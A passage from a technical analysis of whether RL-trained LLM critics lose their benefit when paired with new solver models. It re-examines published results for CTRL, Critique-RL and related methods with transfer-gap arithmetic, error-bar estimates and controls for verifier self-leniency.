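&+\big[g(B,B)-g(B,A)-g(A,B)+g(A,A)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bracket is the effect of a new author, the second is the effect of a new reviser, and the third is the additional effect of changing both together. If the gains are $g(A,A)=8$, $g(B,A)=5$, $g(A,B)=6$ and $g(B,B)=2$, the gap of −6 consists of −3 from the author, −2 from the reviser and −1 from the combination. The experiment needs eight cells instead of four because each author-reviser pairing requires both critics.

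Kim and colleagues gave the same critique to a smaller and a larger reviser, but their critics were untrained. A test for overfitting would repeat this reviser swap with critiques from before and after training. Because both revisers read identical critiques, a difference in gain between them cannot come from the critic's verdicts.

Changing only the draft's author makes the result harder to interpret, because the reviser must repair another model's draft, which may be harder or easier than repairing its own. The author can also have a large effect on results without any critic training. *RealCritic* (2025) compares models criticising their own answers with the same models criticising other models' answers. Wrong-to-right improvements were typically below 5% for their own answers, but 30–45% for other models' answers on basic benchmarks such as grade-school mathematics. *Variation in Verification*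 crossed 15 untrained verifiers with 15 solvers and found that solver strength matters too. Without the untrained critic as a baseline, an experimenter could mistake either effect for a result of training.

#### Wording

For the rewording test suggested earlier, a language model can rewrite the training solver's wrong answers in the held-out solver's style while keeping the errors. For the reverse test, it can rewrite the held-out solver's answers in the training solver's style. As a control, it should also reword answers without changing their style, because rewriting can itself hide or add errors.

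Part of this is easy to automate for programs. Xie and colleagues already standardize programs' layout and variable names to measure how much a revision changed the code. Running the critic on the standardized programs would show how much it depends on naming and formatting, and the unit tests could confirm that each program still fails.

Rewording answers has had little effect in tests on models that were not trained as critics of one solver. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 model-written answers to the same 14 problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more marks on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the model-written ones. The researchers rewrote 72 badly misgraded student answers in a standard format, and the grades for 88.9% of them were still off by at least two marks. Some of the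 eight that improved might have done so on a second grading without being rewritten, since the researchers chose all 72 because they had been misgraded the first time.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) takes claims that GPT-5-mini wrote and compares them with reworded versions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.0-Flash judged both versions, and neither model consistently favoured the original wording. The test used only 50 claims per domain, so it could have missed a modest bias. It also doesn't rule out that a critic trained on one solver would learn to rely on that solver's wording, because the study did not train a critic this way.

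#### A fixed bank of errors

A bank is a saved collection of answers from several solvers, with each answer labeled by its solver and each error by its type. The critic judges the same answers before and after training. Comparing its detection rates for each error type shows which types training helped it detect and which it did not. In the previous section's invented example, a bank would show that detection of invalid inferences fell even though overall detection rose.

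Error-type labels also help show whether a gap in overall detection comes from a different mix of errors or from other causes. If the critic catches arithmetic slips equally often in both solvers' answers, the gap must come from how often each solver makes each type of error, or from how well the critic detects other types. If it catches a smaller share of the held-out solver's arithmetic slips, the mix is not enough to explain the gap. The bank also needs correct answers, because a critic that rejects every answer catches every error.

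Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used a bank of this kind, without the comparison before and after training. Six vision-language models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers by all six without knowing who had written them. Some models accept more answers than others, and some models' errors are more plausible than others'. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

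$$
\log\frac{P(v\text{ accepts an error by }s)}{P(v\text{ rejects it})}=\alpha_v+\beta_s+\gamma_v\,\mathbf{1}[v=s].
$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the leniency of verifier $v$, $\beta_s$ is how easily errors by solver $s$ pass in general, and $\gamma_v$ is the extra leniency of a verifier towards its own errors. All six models showed this extra leniency, with odds ratios $e^{\gamma_v}$ from 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32 and about 90% at 8.53.

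The same model can test for overfitting if $\gamma$ stands for errors by the training solver and the experimenter estimates it before and after training. A fall in $\gamma$ would mean the critic had become better at rejecting that solver's errors in particular. The starting value matters because CTRL's critic began as a copy of its training solver, so it may have been unusually lenient towards that solver's mistakes. Training could then have corrected a weakness that never applied to GPT-4o, which would produce a negative transfer gap by itself.

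Testing a critic on a bank of answers measures only discrimination, because nobody revises the answers. The same is true of CTRL's test on JudgeBench, where the critic picked the better of two GPT-4o answers 64.3% of the time.

### CTRL's results with GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues published results for all four cells of a full swap on three programming benchmarks but did not calculate the transfer gap. The untrained critic is the original Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the percentage of correct programs after one round of critique and revision.

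| Solver | Benchmark | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 | +3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 | +1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 | +1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Average | 38.75 | 39.45 | 41.27 | +1.82 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 | +2.79 |
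| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 | −1.97 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 | +1.16 |
| GPT-4o | Average | 43.53 | 44.09 | 44.75 | +0.66 |

The average gain falls from 1.82 points with the training solver to 0.66 with GPT-4o, a transfer gap of −1.16. The gap is −0.61 points on CodeContests, −3.04 on LiveCodeBench and +0.15 on MBPP+. Most of the gain transfers on CodeContests and all of it does on MBPP+, but on LiveCodeBench GPT-4o does better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

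After five rounds of critique and revision, the gains are larger and so are the gaps.

| Benchmark | Gain with Qwen2.5-Coder | Gain with GPT-4o | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | +7.03 | +5.93 | −1.10 |
| LiveCodeBench | +3.75 | −1.43 | −5.18 |
| MBPP+ | +2.65 | +1.86 | −0.79 |
| Average | +4.47 | +2.12 | −2.35 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their approach "generalizes well" to different solvers and tasks. On the project's web page, they cite a 23.5% relative improvement for GPT-4o on CodeContests, from 20.61% with no critique to 25.45% after five rounds. The claim holds when the baseline is no critique, since the trained critic improved GPT-4o's results on all three benchmarks, after one round and after five. But that baseline doesn't separate the effect of training from the help that the untrained critic already gave. After one round, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's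 average by 1.22 points, while the untrained critic raised it by 0.56.

The published shares of repaired and spoiled programs show that the gain was lost mainly in repairs. Averaged over the benchmarks, training reduced the share of spoiled programs by 1.07 points with Qwen2.5-Coder and by 0.88 with GPT-4o, so most of the critic's added caution transferred. Training raised the share of repaired programs by 0.75 points with Qwen2.5-Coder but lowered it by 0.22 with GPT-4o.

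LiveCodeBench accounts for nearly all of that difference. When GPT-4o was the solver on this benchmark, the untrained critic's advice repaired 3.93% of programs and the trained critic's repaired 2.14%. The two solvers start at similar accuracy there (30.54% and 32.32%), so a shortage of wrong programs to repair cannot be the reason.

This fits a critic that has become too specialised in helping Qwen2.5-Coder, but swapping the solver changed both the model that wrote the solutions and the model that revised them. The trained critic may have missed more of GPT-4o's errors, or it may have found them and given advice that GPT-4o used less well. GPT-4o was also the only held-out solver, so the results can't show whether other models would lose as much. This kind of training may also help GPT-4o less, whichever solver the critic trained with.

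A second critic, trained on GPT-4o, would help to rule out that last possibility. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the critics trained on each solver, the average advantage of a matched pair is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S_A(Q_A)+S_B(Q_B)-S_A(Q_B)-S_B(Q_A)\big].
$$

A solver that is hard for both critics to help lowers one positive and one negative term equally, so the effect cancels.

### How much data a firm verdict needs

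Xie and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds but gave no standard errors. Their percentages are consistent with benchmarks of 165, 112 and 378 problems, with five attempts per problem. LiveCodeBench, which accounts for most of the average gap, is therefore the smallest, with 560 attempts. On that benchmark, training added 6 correct programs with Qwen2.5-Coder and removed 11 with GPT-4o.

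*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question from noise due to the choice of questions. More seeds reduce only the first kind. Xie and colleagues plot standard errors across seeds for CodeContests, but these leave out noise from the choice of questions because every run used the same problems.

The published shares allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. They imply that both critics reviewed the same first answers, so the results can differ only where at least one critic's advice changed a program from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On LiveCodeBench, such cases make up between 2.0% and 8.0% of attempts with GPT-4o and between 1.1% and 7.5% with Qwen2.5-Coder, depending on how often the two critics changed the same programs. If all attempts are independent, the standard error of the transfer gap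 is between 0.7 and 1.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the LiveCodeBench gap runs from −4.5 to −1.6 points at the lower figure, which would be good evidence of a real loss. At the higher figure, it runs from −6.3 to +0.2 and includes zero. The interval for the average gap is −2.0 to −0.4 at the lower figure and −2.8 to +0.5 at the higher. Attempts at the same problem are probably not independent, which would widen all of these intervals. CTRL's results are therefore suggestive evidence of partial transfer, and only results for individual problems could show how strong that evidence is.

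With such results, the right analysis is a paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models through their score differences on each question, which removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. For a solver swap, the corresponding quantity for problem $i$ is

$$
G_i=(T_{B,i}-U_{B,i})-(T_{A,i}-U_{A,i}),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(G)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_i)}{n}},
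$$

where $T_{B,i}$ is the share of attempts at problem $i$ that pass when solver $B$ works with the trained critic, and $n$ is the number of problems. Averaging the attempts first prevents five tries at one problem from counting as five problems.

The number of problems needed to detect a gap of size $\delta$ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$
n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G_i)}{\delta^2}.
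$$

In one of Miller's worked examples, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions. A transfer gap is the difference between two gains, so detecting a 3-point gap would take about twice as many questions if the gains were independent and each was as noisy as that comparison. Under the range of noise estimated for LiveCodeBench, it would take between 260 and 1,350 problems, with one attempt at each. Detecting a 1-point gap takes nine times as many.

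Repeated attempts can partly offset the shortage. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing and averaging reduce that to 2–4 points.

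An experimenter should also choose the main comparison before seeing the results. CTRL's swap has results for three benchmarks and two different numbers of rounds, so singling out LiveCodeBench because it shows the largest drop would exaggerate the evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects significance levels for all the comparisons made, including those a researcher might leave out of a report.

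Showing that a gain did transfer takes a different test, since a small experiment can easily miss a real gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, uses two safeguards that would suit a solver swap. The first is to set in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, and to claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. The second is a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In a solver swap, this would mean running the untrained critic twice and checking that the apparent training gain is close to zero.

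Testing on more problems makes the result more certain only for the critic and solvers tested. A claim about the training method also needs several held-out solvers and several critics trained from different random seeds. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found significant differences more often than chance would predict on one benchmark, and less often on another. A transfer gap measured with a single trained critic could likewise be due to chance in its training run.

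## Other reasons a critic does worse on a new solver

A transfer gap too large to be due to chance can arise without overfitting. A stronger solver may make errors that are harder for any critic to detect. The new solver may also have fewer wrong answers to repair, or be more capable than the critic advising it. If the critic was copied from the training solver, its initial leniency towards that solver can inflate that solver's gain.

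### Errors that are harder for every judge

How well a verifier detects errors can depend heavily on the solver, even when training has not fitted the verifier to a particular solver. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each acted as both solver and verifier. Every solver answered each problem 64 times, and every verifier then judged eight of those answers, half right and half wrong where possible. The true positive rate is the share of right answers a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

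Weak solvers also fail on easy problems that strong ones almost always get right, so comparing all their errors would mix the effect of the solver with the effect of problem difficulty. The study therefore computes true negative rates only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once, and true positive rates only on problems that every solver got right at least once.

On these shared problems, true positive rates were mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly with stronger solvers, but true negative rates fell steeply. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier showed the same trend on mathematics, knowledge questions and verbal reasoning.

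The likely reason is that weak solvers' wrong answers more often contain a surface error, which the study defines as a self-contradiction, a basic slip in arithmetic or fact, or a missing final answer. A strong solver may instead miss a case early on and then reason consistently, so the verifier has no contradiction to catch. But GPT-4.1-mini labelled the surface errors and may have overlooked subtler slips by strong solvers, which would exaggerate the decline.

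Marking mistakes can also make a critic look worse on a new solver. Suppose the automatic marking wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. If a solver is right 30% of the time, fewer than 1% of its answers marked wrong are actually right, but if it is right 90% of the time, 15% are. A critic that accepts those answers appears to miss errors. Such mistakes can be common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers that found 38.5% of them correct. *Variation in Verification* guards against this by having language models recheck the answers that its automatic marking rejected. An experiment that swaps solvers needs a similar safeguard, such as having a person check a sample of the answers marked wrong.

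### Critics that share the solver's blind spots

Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the answer with their own. On hard problems in the same study, GPT-4o's own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. A critic that is a copy of the solver may instead repeat the solver's mistake and so approve it. Jin and colleagues had six vision-language models answer medical questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

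Their odds ratios for leniency towards a model's own errors range from 2.32 to 8.53 and are based on 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. The full regression has terms for the verifier, solver, and dataset, and random effects for the question, the answer, and each pairing of question and verifier. The pairing effect matters because a model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. Without this effect, a model that didn't know the answer could look biased towards itself.

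Jin and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own answers regardless of correctness. On a set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the models' preference for their own was on average 7.09 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97). Estimates for individual models ranged from −7 to +26 points and were too noisy to confirm the difference for each model. The results do not show whether shared blind spots or a familiar style cause the leniency. The size of this leniency may also be specific to medical images, where models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often than on general images.

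There is a similar pattern in text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from mathematics and logic puzzles to factual recall. The conference version of the study has the title *Beyond Solving*. The researchers compared models judging their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. For a solver with accuracy $a$ and a verifier that accepts a share $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones,

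$$
\text{Gain}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)f}-a .
$$

With $a=0.5$ and $t=0.9$, raising $f$ from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts the gain from 19 points to 6.

In the main comparison of 21 post-trained models, gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were more accurate solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. In a subset of 12 models, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two came from different families.

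These averages don't separate the effect of kinship from that of solver strength. A strong model judging itself faces a strong solver's errors, which are hard for every judge to detect, but its average for other families includes errors by weaker solvers. Jin and colleagues' regression adjusts for this, so it is better evidence that kinship itself has an effect. Kinship can also distort results that seem to be about strength. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's low detection rate on Qwen3-32B's errors may be partly due to the models being from the same family.

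A critic trained against a copy of itself can show a transfer gap just because it starts out worse at catching its copy's errors. Suppose solver A is a copy of the critic, and before training the critic rejects 30% of A's errors and 50% of comparable errors by solver B. If training raises both rates to 70%, the critic gains 40 points on A and 20 on B. The transfer gap is −20 points, even though the trained critic detects both solvers' errors equally well.

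Xie and colleagues trained CTRL against a copy of itself, and their CodeContests results partly fit this account. With the untrained critic, Qwen2.5-Coder repaired 2.5% of its wrong programs and GPT-4o repaired 4.4%. With the trained critic, they repaired 5.1% and 6.3%. GPT-4o's higher rate before training could be due to the critic starting as the same model as Qwen2.5-Coder, or to GPT-4o being better at revising. But on LiveCodeBench, training raised Qwen2.5-Coder's rate from 3.6% to 4.9% and lowered GPT-4o's from 5.8% to 3.2%. Correcting a critic's leniency towards its own errors can explain why the held-out solver gains less from training, but not why it repairs fewer programs than before.

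Starting the critic from a third model unrelated to either solver should remove most of this effect. Some may remain, since models from different developers can share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges were so correlated that the judges amounted to about two independent votes.

### Room for improvement and the critic's own ability

The training gain also depends on how often the solver is right to begin with. If training changes the recovery rate by $\Delta r$ and the harm rate by $\Delta h$, the gain for a solver with initial accuracy $a$ is

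$$
g=(1-a)\,\Delta r-a\,\Delta h .
$$

An experimenter can remove this effect by combining the held-out solver's changes in the two rates with the training solver's initial accuracy. For CTRL after one round, this widens the gap on CodeContests from −0.6 to −1.2 points and the average gap from −1.2 to −1.4. GPT-4o's higher initial accuracy therefore made the gap look smaller than it was. Much of the benefit of training came from keeping correct programs correct, and GPT-4o started with more of them on CodeContests.

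A stronger solver's remaining errors also tend to fall on harder problems, which the critic may be unable to solve. In *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers. On hard problems, however, greater solving ability helped little, and in mathematics the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off at about 0.65.

Xie and colleagues included critics smaller than their solvers in their test with untrained Qwen2.5-Coder models. The table shows the percentage change in the number of CodeContests problems solved, compared with no critique.

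| Solver | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33.33 | +22.22 | −11.11 |
| 14B | −9.09 | −9.09 | +9.09 |
| 32B | 0.00 | +30.00 | +50.00 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that critics less capable than their solvers typically make results worse, but only one of the three pairings with a smaller critic did worse. Another stayed level, and the third improved by 30%. The loss was 9.09%, or one eleventh, which is probably a difference of a single problem. The largest loss came from a critic and solver of equal size.

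These critics also had the results of running the programs, so they did not have to work out whether a program was wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the quality of their advice than of whether a weak critic can detect a strong solver's errors. Averaged over the three critics, the 32-billion-parameter solver improved by 27%, while the two smaller ones did slightly worse than with no critique, so stronger solvers did not benefit less in this test. All three solvers solved few problems at first, so they all had plenty of room to improve.

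An experimenter can guard against both explanations by including a held-out solver that is weaker than the training solver. Its errors should be easier to detect, and there are more of them to repair. If training the critic improves detection much less on this solver than on the training solver, the held-out solver's strength cannot be the reason.

### What each control removes

Comparison with the untrained critic in the four-cell design removes any effect that changes both critics' results by the same number of points. For example, if GPT-4o is better at revising and this helps both critics equally, the effect cancels. But harder errors can shrink the difference between a good critic and a poor one. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier narrowed as solvers improved, although the study trained neither model on any solver's answers. Similarly, if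 training made a critic better in general, its advantage over the untrained critic could shrink with a stronger solver.

One way to check for this is to add a better critic that was trained with neither solver. Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which comes close to being such a critic. The table gives each critic's average advantage over the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder critic, in percentage points.

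| Critic | Rounds | With Qwen2.5-Coder | With GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 | −0.39 |
| CTRL | 1 | +1.82 | +0.66 | −1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | +1.68 | +0.42 | −1.26 |
| CTRL | 5 | +4.47 | +2.12 | −2.35 |

CTRL loses more points than GPT-4o on the new solver, but it started with a larger advantage. After one round, CTRL keeps 36% of its advantage and GPT-4o keeps 44%. After five rounds, CTRL keeps 47% and GPT-4o only 25%. Much of CTRL's transfer gap could therefore arise because the new solver is harder to help, whichever critic is used. The comparison is rough, because the differences are small and GPT-4o was criticising its own programs when it was also the solver, which may have made its critiques lenient. A capable critic from an unrelated model family would provide a better comparison.

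To control for differences in which problems the solvers got wrong, the experimenter can compare recovery rates only on problems that both solvers first got wrong, and harm rates only on those that both got right. With one answer per problem, this match is unreliable, because a strong solver may have failed by bad luck on a problem it usually solves, and it will then recover with almost any advice. Sampling many answers per problem lets the experimenter match problems by how often each solver succeeds. Even then, one solver's errors on a problem can be harder to correct than the other's. Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 68% to 17% appeared on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once.

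Matching error types gets closer to the errors themselves. With a labelled bank, the experimenter can calculate how many of solver B's errors the critic would detect if B made each type of error as often as solver A:

$$
D_{B\mid A}=\sum_k p_{A,k}\,d_{B,k}.
$$

Here $p_{A,k}$ is the share of A's errors that are of type $k$, and $d_{B,k}$ is the critic's detection rate for B's errors of that type. In the earlier invented example, the critic detected each type at the same rate for both solvers, so this adjustment removes the entire 20-point gap.

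Adjusting for error type removes too much of the gap, because part of it was real overfitting. Training on solver A had taught the critic to catch arithmetic slips and overlook invalid inferences, and the adjustment hides this specialisation along with any differences between the solvers that are unrelated to overfitting. The adjusted figure shows only whether the critic treats the same type of error differently depending on which solver made it.

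Training a second critic on B, from the same starting model, can show whether invalid inferences are hard for any critic to learn to catch. If the second critic learns to catch them and the first does not, the difference is due to the choice of training solver.

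## How trained critics have performed with new solvers

Kim and colleagues ran half of the experiment just described. They trained critics for different solvers from the same starting model, but tested them all with one solver. Others paired a trained critic with a new solver, as Xie and colleagues did with CTRL and GPT-4o. Besides CTRL, two methods have the results from before and after training that are needed to measure a transfer gap. With Critique-RL, most of the training gain disappeared on competition mathematics, largely because the new solvers had few errors left to repair. RCO's gain was larger for the held-out solver than for the training solvers.

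### Three critics for one solver

Kim and colleagues trained three critics with the TAISCORE reward, which is higher for critiques that the solver follows and benefits from. All three started as Qwen3-8B and had the same training budget. They differed only in which solver wrote and revised the responses during training: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B.

Each critic then reviewed Qwen3-8B's responses, and Qwen3-8B revised them. A judge selected the revisions that were better than the first responses. Kim and colleagues paired each selected revision with its first response and used the pairs to train Qwen3-8B with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two answers. They then scored the retrained Qwen3-8B on WritingBench without a critic. The scores therefore measure how much the solver learned from each critic's advice, not how much a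 critique improved a particular response.

The table also includes two critics from another experiment in the paper, which used the same DPO procedure. One is gpt-oss-120B without any critic training. The other was trained on Qwen3-8B's first responses, but its reward was based only on a rating of the critique, not on the revision.

| Critic | Solver used in its training | Qwen3-8B's score after DPO | Gain over 72.33 |
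|---|---|---|---|
| TAISCORE | Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | +3.63 |
| gpt-oss-120B | None | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| Rewarded for critique quality | Qwen3-8B (first responses only) | 75.18 | +2.85 |
| TAISCORE | Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | +2.75 |
| TAISCORE | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | +2.29 |

The matched critic beat the other two TAISCORE critics by 0.88 and 1.34 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that critics remain useful to other solvers but work best with their own. The matched critic also beat gpt-oss-120B, a larger model not trained as a critic, but both mismatched critics did worse than gpt-oss-120B. A developer with a TAISCORE critic for Qwen3-4B would have got slightly better results by prompting gpt-oss-120B instead.

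Qwen3-8B was the solver in every test, so the differences cannot come from harder errors or less room for improvement. They also look too large to be sampling noise in the responses, since the matched critic's score had a standard deviation of only 0.12 over three sets of outputs. That figure does not include variation between training runs, and Kim and colleagues report only one critic for each solver.

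Another explanation is that the mismatched critics are worse with every solver. Llama-3.2-3B is a weak reviser, so it may often have failed to carry out good advice, which would have made the reward a poor measure of critique quality. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues would have to test the critics with Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B as the solver. If the critic trained with Qwen3-8B did best there too, it would simply be the better critic.

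The experiment also has no result for the untrained Qwen3-8B critic, so the gain from training is unknown. The mismatched critics achieved 76% and 63% of the matched critic's total improvement, but some of that improvement would have occurred without training. If the untrained critic raised the score by 2 points, for example, training would have added 1.63 points for the matched critic but only 0.75 and 0.29 for the mismatched critics, so more than half of the benefit of training would depend on the match.

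The DPO step may also have hidden part of the difference. The judge discarded revisions that were no better than the first response, so a critic's worst advice never affected the solver's training. When Kim and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B's revisions directly, the matched critic led gpt-oss-120B by 1.29 points, compared with 0.55 after DPO. Its leads over two critics trained with other rewards also shrank after DPO, from 0.67 to 0.33 and from 0.88 to 0.78. The mismatched critics might therefore have fallen further behind if the researchers had scored the resulting revisions directly.

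### Critique-RL with two stronger solvers

Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B critic with a Qwen2.5-7B solver, using a two-stage reward for accurate verdicts and successful revisions. They also tested this kind of critic with two stronger solvers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Distill below) writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a much larger model from the critic's own family. Each new solver wrote and revised its own answers.

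Xi and colleagues probably used the same trained critic in both pairings. They do not say so outright, but they cite the results as evidence that a trained critic can work with other, stronger solvers, which would make little sense if they had trained a new critic for each one.

In their experiment with Llama3.2-3B, Xi and colleagues appear to have trained a new critic for the new solver, since they normally build both from the same base model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning added 2.2 points to the accuracy of Llama3.2-3B's revised answers, compared with 6.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B. No critic changed solvers here, so the method can help one pair of models much less than another even without overfitting to a solver.

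The natural baseline for the probable swaps is the critic after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The next table shows results on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Xi and colleagues used the full test set for Qwen2.5-7B and a 500-problem version, MATH-500, for the two new solvers. They also ran their own versions of CTRL and Retroformer, an earlier method that, like CTRL, rewards only the solver's results.

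| Critic | Accuracy after revision: Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-72B | Verdict accuracy: Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 84.60 | 79.14 | – | – | – |
| Supervised only | 51.84 | 85.60 | 79.20 | 67.59 | 83.40 | 80.20 |
| Retroformer | 52.34 | 85.80 | 79.20 | 68.03 | 84.80 | 80.60 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 85.80 | 79.40 | 71.42 | 84.80 | 79.40 |
| Critique-RL | 58.40 | 86.60 | 80.34 | 85.20 | 93.00 | 89.20 |

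Reinforcement learning with the Critique-RL reward raised accuracy by 6.56 points with the training solver, 1.00 with R1-Distill and 1.14 with Qwen2.5-72B. The transfer gap, which is the gain with a new solver minus the gain with the training solver, is −5.56 points for R1-Distill and −5.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. Xi and colleagues note that the gains are smaller with the larger solver.

Differences in how many problems the solvers initially got wrong can explain most of this gap without overfitting. Qwen2.5-7B got 54% wrong at first, compared with 15% for R1-Distill and 21% for Qwen2.5-72B. If the training gain were proportional to the number of wrong answers, it would be 1.86 points with R1-Distill and 2.52 with Qwen2.5-72B. The actual gains fall short of these figures by only 0.86 and 1.38 points, or about four and seven problems out of 500. These shortfalls could be due to chance, or to the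 remaining errors being harder to repair.

The result for Qwen2.5-72B is also uncertain. Accuracies of 79.14% and 80.34% cannot come from grading one answer to each of 500 problems, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.2%. Both are possible on the full MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems. If Xi and colleagues took these two figures from the full set and the others from MATH-500, the 1.14-point gain comes from comparing scores on different sets of problems.

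Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to revise its answers in response to critiques, but they do not mention doing the same for the new solvers. A solver without this training might benefit less from any critic, which would shrink the measured difference between good and poor critics.

#### Better verdicts, few extra repairs

The critic's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones transferred well to new solvers. Reinforcement learning removed 54% of its mistaken verdicts on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the training solver, 58% on R1-Distill's and 45% on Qwen2.5-72B's. In percentage points, the gain was smaller with the new solvers (9.60 and 9.00, compared with 17.61), but the supervised critic had also made fewer mistakes on their answers before reinforcement learning.

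A critic that approved all of R1-Distill's answers would have a verdict accuracy of 84.6%, so high accuracy alone is not impressive. The supervised critic scored slightly below this baseline. The Critique-RL critic scored 93.0%, which required rejecting more than half of R1-Distill's wrong answers.

Those correct rejections led to few repairs. Wrong answers that the critic rejected made up at least 8.4% of R1-Distill's answers, but revision raised accuracy by only 2.0 points. The figures were at least 10.1% and 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-72B, and at least 39.5% and 12.7 points for the training solver, Qwen2.5-7B. The net improvement was therefore at most 24% of the rejected wrong answers with R1-Distill, 12% with Qwen2.5-72B and 32% with Qwen2.5-7B. The critic's advice may have suited the new solvers less well, or their remaining mistakes may have been harder to fix whatever the advice. Swapping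 the model that revises the answers could separate these explanations.

The CTRL critic shows the opposite pattern in its verdicts. Its training reduced mistaken verdicts by 12% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% with R1-Distill, but increased them by 4% with Qwen2.5-72B. Its accuracy gain fell from 2.02 points to 0.20, or one problem out of 500, with each new solver. These numbers are small, but they suggest that rewarding a critic directly for accurate verdicts teaches a skill that transfers better than one learned only through the solver's revisions.

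#### New solvers and new subjects together

Xi and colleagues repeated the test on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance and which none of the critics had trained on. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 800 questions. On that count, reinforcement learning added 7 correct answers with Qwen2.5-7B (the training solver), 5 with R1-Distill and 15 with Qwen2.5-72B. The transfer gaps are therefore about −0.3 points for R1-Distill and +1.0 for Qwen2.5-72B. There is no sign of a loss with the new solvers, but the gain with the training solver was too small for much of a loss to appear.

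Both critics judged R1-Distill's answers to TheoremQA poorly. The supervised critic's verdicts were correct 24.4% of the time and the Critique-RL critic's 51.1%, which Xi and colleagues describe as double the baselines. But R1-Distill answered only 21.6% of the questions correctly at first, so a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.4%. The supervised critic rejected at most 31% of the wrong answers, and the Critique-RL critic rejected between 38% and 65%. Without verdict accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, we can't tell whether the critics struggled because of the new subjects or the new solver.

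R1-Distill gained 8.1 points with the supervised critic on this benchmark, even though the critic missed most of R1-Distill's errors. Much of the improvement may have come from a second attempt. A control in which the solver revises its answer without a critique, like the one Kim and colleagues used, would show how much.

### Critics trained with four solvers

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* reports the opposite result with a new solver. Its method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), rewards a critique according to how often a judge prefers the answers revised with it to the first answer. The researchers trained five critics on dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and programming. Each critic learned from 8,000 first answers, 2,000 from each of four Llama models. In the test, a held-out solver, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, wrote the first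 answers and revised them.

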